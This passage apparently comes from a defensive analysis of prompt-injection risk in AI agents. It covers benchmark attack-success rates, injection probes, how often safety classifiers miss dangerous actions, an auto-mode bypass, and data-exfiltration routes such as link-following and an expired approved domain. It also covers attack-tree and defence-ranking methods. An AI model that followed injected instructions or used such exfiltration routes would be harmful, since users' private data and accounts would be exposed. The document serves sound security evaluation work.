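For Fable 5, with p at 0.6%, the formula predicts 8.6% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 6.5%. Even if Anthropic rounded p up from 0.55%, the formula would predict 7.9%. Opus 5's measured rate is also lower than the formula predicts.

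The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because some scenarios are easier to break than others. An attacker breaks the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later attempts can add to the count only in the harder scenarios, which rarely or never break. The formula is correct for a single scenario with a known rate, but it overestimates the result for an average over scenarios with different rates.

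The formula works well for Fable 5.1. Five successes in 7,124 runs is a rate of 0.07%, which gives 1.05% for 15 attempts, close to the reported 1.0%. This match doesn't show that the scenarios are equally vulnerable, because with so few successes, the chance of success in 15 attempts is roughly 15 times the chance in one unless a scenario breaks very easily. This benchmark therefore can't show much about how vulnerability varies across scenarios, but a stronger attack with more attempts can.

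### Coding: 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios

Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its results. For coding, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded (the attempt-level rate) and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded (the scenario-level rate).

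Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and Shade broke 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 77.5%. Both rates describe the same attempts.

If each attempt had a 9.26% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of a scenario surviving 200 independent attempts would be 0.9074²⁰⁰, or about four in a billion, and Shade would have broken all 40. Since nine survived, their rates must be far below the average, so the vulnerability is concentrated in the other 31.

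If those 31 scenarios were equally vulnerable, each would break in about 12% of attempts. But the successful attacks could be concentrated in a few scenarios. The two published figures would be the same if three scenarios always broke, one broke 57% of the time, and the other 27 each broke once in 200 attempts.

An attacker who made only ten independent attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would break about 56% of them on average in the first case and about 13% in the second. An owner can't tell from the published pair of rates which case is closer to the truth, but could tell from the success rate for each scenario, or from the share of scenarios broken within 1, 10, 50 and 200 attempts.

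Browser results show the same concentration on a smaller scale. Anthropic's own test has 110 environments with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 successes were in just ten environments, where 29 of 100 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 26 environments would have had at least one success.

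One cause of these differences is that an earlier model answers some requests in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it happens when a classifier suspects that a request concerns dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology. In the browser test, fallbacks made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of fallbacks and 0.9% of other attempts. The scenarios that set off the classifier may also have been easier to attack for other reasons, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

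An owner using such results should therefore look for the scenarios most like the agent's own work. For an agent that does security work in a code repository and often triggers the fallback, the average over all scenarios could be much too low.

### Injection probes: a 4.5-fold or a 1.7-fold improvement

Anthropic repeated the coding test with injection probes, which check tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

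| Fable 5.1, coding | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% | 4.5-fold |
| Broken scenarios | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 1.7-fold |

Both reductions are correct, and they differ because 200 attempts can break a scenario even when each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, as a simple model, that the probes lower the success rate per attempt 4.5-fold in every scenario. This would noticeably improve the scenario-level rate only where the success rate per attempt was already low. If a scenario's success rate fell from 20% to 4.4%, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would still be almost certain to break it. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.22%, the chance of breaking the scenario within 200 attempts would fall from 87% to 36%.

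Against a strong enough attacker, the probes hardly reduce the scenario-level rate. Gray Swan trained a second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against this version, the probes lowered Fable 5.1's attempt-level rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. For Opus 5, the attempt-level rate fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade broke all 40 scenarios with and without the probes.

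Which reduction matters depends on how many times the attacker can try. The probes help a lot against someone who can send an agent only one message, since that attacker succeeds at roughly the attempt-level rate. If the attacker can send 200 messages without anyone noticing, the scenario-level rate applies and the probes help much less. An owner can reduce the number of attempts by limiting messages from strangers or disconnecting an agent after several alarms.

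The attempt-level rate is hard to apply when one attacker has many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Copies of the same email tend to succeed or fail together, so even if different attacks succeed 2% of the time on average, that email could compromise close to zero or close to a thousand agents, rather than about 20.

Small differences between the columns can also be due to chance. For Sonnet 5 without thinking (reasoning the model writes before it acts), the success rate per attempt in the first coding test rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when the probes were on, and the number of broken scenarios rose from four to seven. Those rates are about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts, a difference too small to suggest that the probes do harm.

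### Rankings that reverse

On the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, with attack success rates of 1.0% and 4.8% respectively within 15 attempts, but on the first adaptive coding test it did worse than both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The table shows results with thinking enabled and no injection probes. Each cell gives the attack success rate per attempt, followed by the number of broken scenarios.

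| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.3% (7 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Graphical computer use | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Browser | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |

In coding, Opus 5 has a lower rate than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but a higher rate against the stronger one. On the same scenarios, the stronger attacker raised Opus 5's rate 34-fold and Fable 5.1's about sixfold. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate of the three against both attackers when the probes are off. With the probes on, Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate against the stronger attacker, at 12.80%, compared with 15.76% for Sonnet 5 and 18.21% for Opus 5.

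Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's poor result against the first attacker almost entirely to fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks.

The test therefore mostly measured Opus 4.8. The result is still relevant to an owner, because an attacker faces whichever model answers. But 9.26% is a poor guide to an agent whose work seldom triggers the classifier. Because the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 received, the 369 direct answers are also a poor guide to how that model would have handled the rest.

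The number of fallbacks also can't explain the whole gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. If attacks on those requests had succeeded at the same 9.77% rate, Opus 5's overall rate would have been at least 5.6%, about twice the measured 2.68%. Attacks on the requests that fell back from Opus 5 must therefore have been less effective than attacks on those that fell back from Fable 5.1, either because the requests were harder to attack or for some other reason.

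In graphical computer use, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in five of 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, and against Fable 5.1 in two, each in a different scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower attack success rate per attempt and Opus 5 the lower rate per scenario, although Anthropic notes that differences this small can't be distinguished from noise.

The order of the surfaces also reverses between the two tests. On the fixed benchmark, the screen appears to be Fable 5.1's weakest surface, with an attack success rate of 4.1% against 0.3% for coding. In the Shade tests, 0.07% of attempts succeeded on the screen and 9.26% in coding. The fallback is again a likely reason, since it answered only 10% of Fable 5.1's requests in the screen test. The two tests also use different scenarios and attacks. An analyst who protects the weakest surface first would choose the screen based on the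 fixed benchmark and coding based on the Shade tests.

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, showed a more extreme version of this pattern, according to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a constrained coding environment, attacks never succeeded. On a graphical interface with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

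Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and the September screen test had 14. An attacker with 200 tries would therefore almost certainly break some targets and fail against others, rather than have a 78.6% chance against each. If every target had the same 17.8% chance of being broken per attempt, 200 tries would have broken all 14.

### Why Opus 5 went from 2.0% to 4.8%

The same model can get different results on the same benchmark. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% in the system card that Anthropic published for the model in July 2026, and 4.8% in the September card.

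Part of the reason is that the benchmark had grown. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the resulting attacks, because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic reports only on models that were not targets. For the September card, it dropped some older models that had been targets in recent competitions. It could then use the data from those competitions for the remaining models, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

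If the other 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to bring the overall average to 4.8%. That is possible, but Gray Swan also changed the test conditions. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so an earlier model may answer some of Opus 5's requests. The published figures don't show how much of the rise comes from each change.

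The two September figures show an almost fivefold reduction in risk from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1. Both models faced the same attacks with their classifiers on, so this comparison is better than setting Fable 5.1's 1.0% from September against Opus 5's 2.0% from July, which would suggest that the risk had only halved.

The adaptive tests have a similar problem. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The September card has the corrected results, so an analyst should use those instead of the earlier figures.

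### Is the test attacker realistic?

Anthropic warns that its Shade tests strongly favour the attacker. Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Most real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up, and each failed attempt gives the target's owner another chance to notice them. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test rather than a prediction of real attacks.

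This is a good reason not to read 56.87% as the chance that an ordinary malicious email will work, but it applies less to widely sold products. An attacker can buy a subscription to a popular coding assistant, practise on a private copy and send the real target only the best attack, so the target's owner never sees the failures. Attackers have less to practise on when an agent has unusual tools and private instructions.

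The Shade rate also isn't an upper limit, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't let it adapt to Fable 5.1 during the test. Similarly, the browser attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. An attacker who could practise on the model being tested might do better than either result suggests.

Fixed benchmarks more clearly understate risk. Anthropic notes that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. For Fable 5.1, the fixed benchmark gave a 15-attempt attack success rate of 0.3% for coding. Shade broke most of its coding scenarios, although it had 200 attempts and used different scenarios.

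A cautious owner could use the fixed benchmark as an estimate for attackers who copy known attacks and the Shade results for attackers who develop their own. The number of attempts matters even for a skilled attacker. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the scenario-level rate for one attempt equals the attempt-level rate. For Fable 5.1 in coding, with the first Shade attacker and no probes, that rate is 9%, and it rises to 78% with repeated attempts.

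### What OpenAI's figures allow an owner to compare

OpenAI also publishes prompt injection results, but the figures in press and vendor accounts are mostly pass rates by type of attack. The security company NeuralTrust's account of the June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives robustness scores of 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 for function calls. If these scores are pass rates, 9% of the attacks through function calls succeeded.

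TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and more often on attacks through tools and outside content. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so they no longer showed much difference between models.

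Testing against a new attacker solves that problem but makes comparison between companies harder. A difference between a GPT-Red result and a Shade result could come from the models or the attackers. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to find and fix weaknesses in its models, so they may be better prepared for this attacker than for an unfamiliar one.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol has a robustness of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The corresponding attack success rates are 0.01% and 2.87%. An owner whose agent reads mail or web pages needs the indirect rate, which is almost 300 times the direct rate.

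The 2.87% figure is not directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 0.1% for a single attempt or 1.0% for 15, because the tests used different attacks. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If 2.87% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and every target is equally vulnerable, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 35% of the time.

Gray Swan's benchmark compares developers more directly because the models face the same set of attacks. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These figures also come from Anthropic's card, and the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking classifiers but without defences specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other companies'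 models ran with whatever safeguards their public versions include.

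## What does a test that finds no successful attack show?

In a security test in the summer of 2026, a company attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 720 times and never succeeded. The true risk can still be well above zero after a test like this. The testers may have made too few attempts to see a rare success, used fixed attacks where a real attacker would adapt, or left out the route that a real attacker would take.

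### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code traditionally asks users to approve commands before it runs them, and they approve 97% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Probes also check tool results for prompt injections.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran each of 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times on every model. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have caused harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

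| Agent | Safeguard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |

The attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against another current agent with a similar safeguard. The test therefore showed that three Claude models in auto mode resisted a set of unfamiliar attacks that could work against other agents. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in either company's own browser extension.

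The test shows much less about auto mode, because nearly all the attacks failed without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode. A classifier that stopped only half of all attacks would have had a one in four chance of stopping both.

The classifier did miss some dangerous actions in other tests, which started from the action itself instead of an injected text. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with paid testers. Even after Anthropic had strengthened it, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These results are compatible with a test that found no successful injection, because an injection has to steer the model into a dangerous action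 before the classifier can miss it.

In its announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic staff member making the stronger claim that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but he wanted more independent confirmation before believing it.

### The rule of three

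The usual formula for a standard error gives zero whenever no attempt succeeds, so it can't measure the uncertainty in this case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe the standard replacement, the rule of three, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n is a good approximation to the 95% upper bound on its probability.

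The rule follows from the probability that all n attempts fail, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

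The test of one Claude model in auto mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario may succeed or fail together, like rewordings of one attack. If they always do, each scenario counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, and the bound is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

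The results can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Every run failed, so all runs of a scenario had the same outcome, and this would be the case whether or not the runs were independent. In Anthropic's later browser test of Fable 5.1, all the successes occurred in ten of 110 environments, which suggests that runs in the same environment are far from independent.

The two bounds also apply to different quantities. If the runs of a scenario differ only by chance, 0.4% bounds the average success rate over these 72 scenarios. The 4% bounds the share of other scenarios of the same kind that an attacker could break. Suppose that 4% of scenarios of this kind always break and the rest never do. A tester who picks 72 at random will miss all the weak ones about 5% of the time, however often each scenario runs. With 100 runs per scenario, the first bound would fall to 0.04%, but the second would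 stay at 4%. Lowering the second to 0.4% would take about 720 different scenarios.

The evidence for any single scenario is weaker still. If an attack fails in all ten runs, the sample is too small for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate.

### Attackers who adapt

Both bounds assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who searches for a weakness breaks that assumption. Suppose one in 10,000 of the texts a tester might try would work every time. A test with 720 random texts has only a 7% chance of including at least one of them. An attacker who finds one after a long search can use it on every attempt.

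In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that change the prompt, fixed attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that learned from its results succeeded more than 95% of the time.

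These attackers had a lot of computing power, and they tested each defence separately. Auto mode was not among the 12, and it combines several safeguards with more recent models, so the 90% is not a forecast for it. But the experiments show that a defence with a near-zero failure rate against fixed attacks can fail almost completely against an adaptive one. The loss was smaller in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), where guards that had nearly stopped a fixed jailbreak failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted.

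Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the test, which helps in comparing the models. But, as in Anthropic's browser tests, nobody tuned the attacks to the agents under test, and an attacker who did might succeed more often. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access control system for agents, likewise warns that tuned attacks might succeed more often against the rival defences it tested, because it attacked them only with texts optimised against other targets.

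### A route outside the test

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacking auto mode by a route that the commissioned test did not include, with success rates of 60% to 80% in small samples.

Samples this small can't establish a rate, but they can show that a route exists. The report doesn't contradict the test, because the commissioned scenarios were all indirect prompt injections, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. More runs of those scenarios would not have revealed the attack. Crosley also reports Anthropic's response that auto mode is a best-effort classifier, not a guarantee.

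Leaving a route out of an attack tree has the same effect as including it as a leaf with a probability of zero. Suppose the routes in the tree have a combined risk of 4% and a missing route works 60% of the time. An attacker who tries every route, including the missing one, then has a 60% to 64% chance of success, but the tree still gives 4%. The average and maximum success rates of the tested routes also leave out the missing route.

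People are poor at noticing such gaps. *Fault Trees*, a 1970s study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein that Routledge reprinted in 2012, found that people were quite insensitive to what had been left out of a tree of possible failures. Such trees often end in a branch for "all other problems", and people should give that branch a higher probability when a named branch is removed. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) confirms that they raise it too little. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew the subject better were less biased but still didn't correct fully. An analyst who looks over a tree and finds it complete has therefore learned little, and needs outside evidence about what is missing.

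### Comparing what independent teams find

When teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives some evidence of how many attacks remain unfound. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, and later catch a second group. If few frogs in the second group have marks, the pond probably contains many that nobody has caught. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposes applying this method to software vulnerabilities.

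Suppose one team finds 12 routes into an agent and another finds 10, with 6 routes on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the routes that exist, there are 20 in total:

total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different routes, so about 4 are still missing. Geer recommends a corrected formula that adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4.

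The method assumes that all routes are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose an agent has 40 routes, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. Each team would find about 11 routes, and about 6.7 would be on both lists. The formula would then give 11 × 11 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 18 routes instead of 40. The easy routes create most of the overlap and make the search look nearly complete. Two teams that work from the same threat catalogue, or use the same language model to suggest attacks, would cause the same error. The estimate is therefore more useful as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

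Geer suggests at least three independent tests of the same target, and cites earlier advice to group flaws by how hard they are to find and to make a separate estimate for each group. Geer also points out that the people who are best at finding vulnerabilities don't publish what they know.

When a test finds no successful attack, the teams can still compare the routes they thought worth trying. Overlap between their lists is evidence about how complete the tree is, but not about how often any route works.

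A count of missing routes also doesn't show how much they matter, since one often-used route can be worse than ten rarely used ones. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) instead estimates that probability by dividing the number of defects that users have reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If an agent's owner has 200 reports of successful attacks, and 8 routes appear in only one report each, the chance that the next report involves a new route is about 8 ÷ 200 = 4%.

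This estimate is too high on average, which is the safer direction, but it can be too low in a particular sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time. It also needs repeated reports of the same flaw, because in a public database with one entry per flaw, every flaw would appear once and the estimate would be 100%. And attackers, unlike ordinary users, move to new routes when an owner closes the old ones.

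*STADS* (2018) applies the same calculation to software tests that have found no errors, by counting the kinds of program behaviour that occurred only once. An agent tester could count sequences of tool calls. If 36 sequences each occurred once in 720 runs, about 5% of further runs would show a new sequence, so the test has not yet covered everything its scenarios can make the agent do. *STADS* limits the result to the tester's search space, so the estimate doesn't cover routes that none of the scenarios could reach.

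### Checking incidents against the tree

Incident records can reveal routes that no tester proposed. For each incident or outside report, the owner looks for a path in the tree from the attacker's entry to the harm. If the tree has no such path, it needs a new branch.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists several risks that the company had missed, none of them from a known criminal attack. Three would expose different gaps in a tree that covers only injected content and unapproved destinations:

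- Outside researchers reported that files in a project could make Claude Code run code before the user had decided whether to trust the project. This route doesn't require the model to follow an instruction.
- In an internal exercise, a colleague persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a malicious prompt. The agent leaked credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. This is a new way of steering the agent, through its own user.
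- Files left Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of approved destinations. This is a new exit.

The share of incidents that don't fit the tree is a rough measure of how incomplete it is. If 3 of 20 don't fit, the tree may be missing the routes behind about 15% of incidents. If 30 independent incidents all fit, up to about 10% of future incidents could still fall outside the tree, by the rule of three.

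The owner should make this check with incidents that happened after the tree was drawn. Anthropic, for example, keeps an internal log of agents' mistakes and used examples from it to explain what auto mode should block. A tree drawn from such a log would fit every incident in it, but that would not show whether the tree covers new ones. Records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to steal data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised call.

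### A leaf for unknown routes

The analyst can account for the remaining uncertainty by adding a leaf to the tree, "a route we have not listed", and stating a probability for it. The next table shows the effect of this leaf alongside the two bounds from the auto mode test. The leaf's probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that this route is independent of the known ones.

| Probability of the unknown leaf | Total if known routes are at 0.4% | Total if known routes are at 4% |
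|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 13.6% |

If the unknown leaf is larger than the bound on the known routes, more runs of the same test hardly lower the total. With the leaf at 5%, ten times as many independent runs would lower the total only from 5.4% to about 5.0%. The owner would learn more by paying a new team to look for other routes.

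The position of the unknown leaf also matters. The prompt that the employee ran was a missing way of steering the agent, and the approved service was a missing exit. A tree with a steering half and an exit half therefore needs an unknown leaf in each half. It also needs one directly under the root for routes that bypass both halves, such as code that runs before the model reads anything.

One objection is that the probability is guesswork, because no test can measure the success rate of a route that nobody has thought of. Two careful analysts could choose 1% and 10%, and the total would look precise even though its largest part is an opinion. An owner could also pick whatever value makes the agent acceptable.

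But leaving the leaf out is also a guess, because it sets the probability at zero. After Rehberger's report and Anthropic's own list of missed risks, zero is harder to defend than 1% or 10%. Under the ordinary rules of probability, later evidence could also never change a value of zero, whereas an analyst who starts at 5% can raise the figure when teams or incidents reveal new routes and lower it when they don't.

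The objection is still a good reason to show the guess. The analyst can report the total with and without the leaf, use a range such as 1% to 10%, and state where the range comes from. Past experience can supply a starting point. If attackers or researchers had broken 3 of 20 comparable agents by an unlisted route within a year of a clean test, the leaf could start at 15% for a year. The other leaves would then have to cover a year too, because probabilities per attempt shouldn't be combined with probabilities per year.

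## Which defence lowers the risk of the whole system most?

An owner can use an attack tree to estimate how much a defence would help before paying for it, by changing the values of the leaves it would affect and recalculating the root's value. As with Schneier's safe, the gain may be small if the attacker has another route that works just as well.

### Cuts and the three-channel example

A cut is a set of leaves whose removal blocks every minimal attack. In the email assistant's four-leaf tree, the two ways of steering the agent form a cut, and so do the two exits. Incoming and outgoing email together are not a cut, because the attacker can still use a web page and a web request.

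Engineers who study accidents use a similar term, "cut set", for nearly the opposite idea. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay, 2015) defines a cut set as a collection of component failures that could make a system fail. In an attack tree, this corresponds to a set of steps that makes the attack succeed.

Suppose an agent follows injected instructions with probability 0.1 and can then send data out through three channels, which work with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. If the channels are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.995.

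| Defence | Calculation | Probability at the root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| Close one strong channel | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Close both strong channels | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Close all three channels | 0.1 × 0 | 0 |
| Halve the injection rate | 0.05 × 0.995 | 0.0498 |

Halving the injection rate lowers the risk at the root about as much as closing both strong channels. Closing the channels one after another lowers that risk by 0.0045, then 0.045, then 0.05. The last closure has about eleven times the effect of the first, even though it closes the weakest channel. An owner who judged each closure separately might never start, because the first one lowers the risk so little.

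The first closure does not reduce the risk from an attacker who tries only the best channel. That attacker succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 before the closure, and with the same probability afterwards by switching to the other strong channel.

The zero in the table is also correct only if the tree is complete. If the tree omits a fourth channel that works half the time, the remaining risk would be 0.05.

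### Birnbaum importance

Birnbaum importance measures how much the root depends on one leaf. It is the probability that the attack reaches the root when the leaf is certain to succeed, minus that probability when the leaf is impossible. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) traces the measure to Birnbaum's 1968 work on reliability. In 2010, Roy, Kim and Trivedi used it to rank defences in a kind of attack tree that includes countermeasures, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*.

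If the leaves are independent, the importance is also the change in the root's probability per unit change in the leaf's probability. For one strong channel in the example, the importance is 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005.

| Leaf | Importance at the start | After closing one strong channel | After closing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Each open strong channel | 0.005 | 0.05 | – |
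| Weak channel | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

To value a defence that affects one leaf, the analyst multiplies the leaf's importance by the change in the leaf's probability. Halving the injection rate gives 0.995 × 0.05 = 0.0498, which matches the fall in the root's probability.

Closing one strong channel makes the other ten times as important, so the analyst has to recalculate the importance after each change. For the same reason, the values of separate defences can't be added together. Closing either strong channel alone lowers the root value by 0.0045, but closing both lowers it by 0.0495, far more than the sum of 0.009. If a defence affects several leaves, the analyst should change them all before recalculating the root.

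Importance also doesn't account for how feasible each defence is. The injection leaf ranks first by far, but nobody knows how to prevent injection completely, whereas ordinary software can fully close a channel.

### Exits that stayed open

Willison has collected cases in which a vendor restricted the ways an agent could send data out but left one open. In one case, Anthropic limited which web addresses Claude's chat assistant could fetch, to stop injected text from putting private data into an address. The assistant could fetch addresses that came from the user or a search, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used those links to obtain a user's name, city and employer, and Anthropic then removed that route.

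Salesforce let its agent's interface load images only from approved domains. One of those domains had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork needed approval to send mail anywhere except the user's own inbox, but opening a message it sent there could load outside images and leak data.

Muruaga measured the effect of one such gap. The study's checker bans pairs of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending external mail. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one banned pair. The banned pairs then form a cut. On 544 data-theft cases from the benchmark InjecAgent, the full set of bans reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. With one pair missing, the rate was 39.9%.

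The bans did less against harm that takes only one action, such as an unwanted payment. In 510 cases of this kind, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded, because they contained no pair to ban.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an attacker needs all three to steal data, completely removing any one of them is a cut, because it blocks every route to the theft.

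Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

Users can also complete the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different sources. Even a single tool server can provide all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public reports written by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

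Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta took the idea partly from the trifecta and partly from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that the guideline lets code combine at most two of untrusted inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

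Meta applies the rule to an email assistant:

| Properties kept | Restriction on the assistant |
|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders |
| A and C | It has no access to real private data, for example in a test environment |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each message |

Each restriction is a cut only if it removes the whole branch. For example, a trusted sender who forwards a stranger's message restores property A.

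Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while property C includes actions such as deleting files. In an update to the post, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a mailbox worth deleting could count as a sensitive system under B. But an agent with only A and C could still post spam under its owner's name, and Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't cover.

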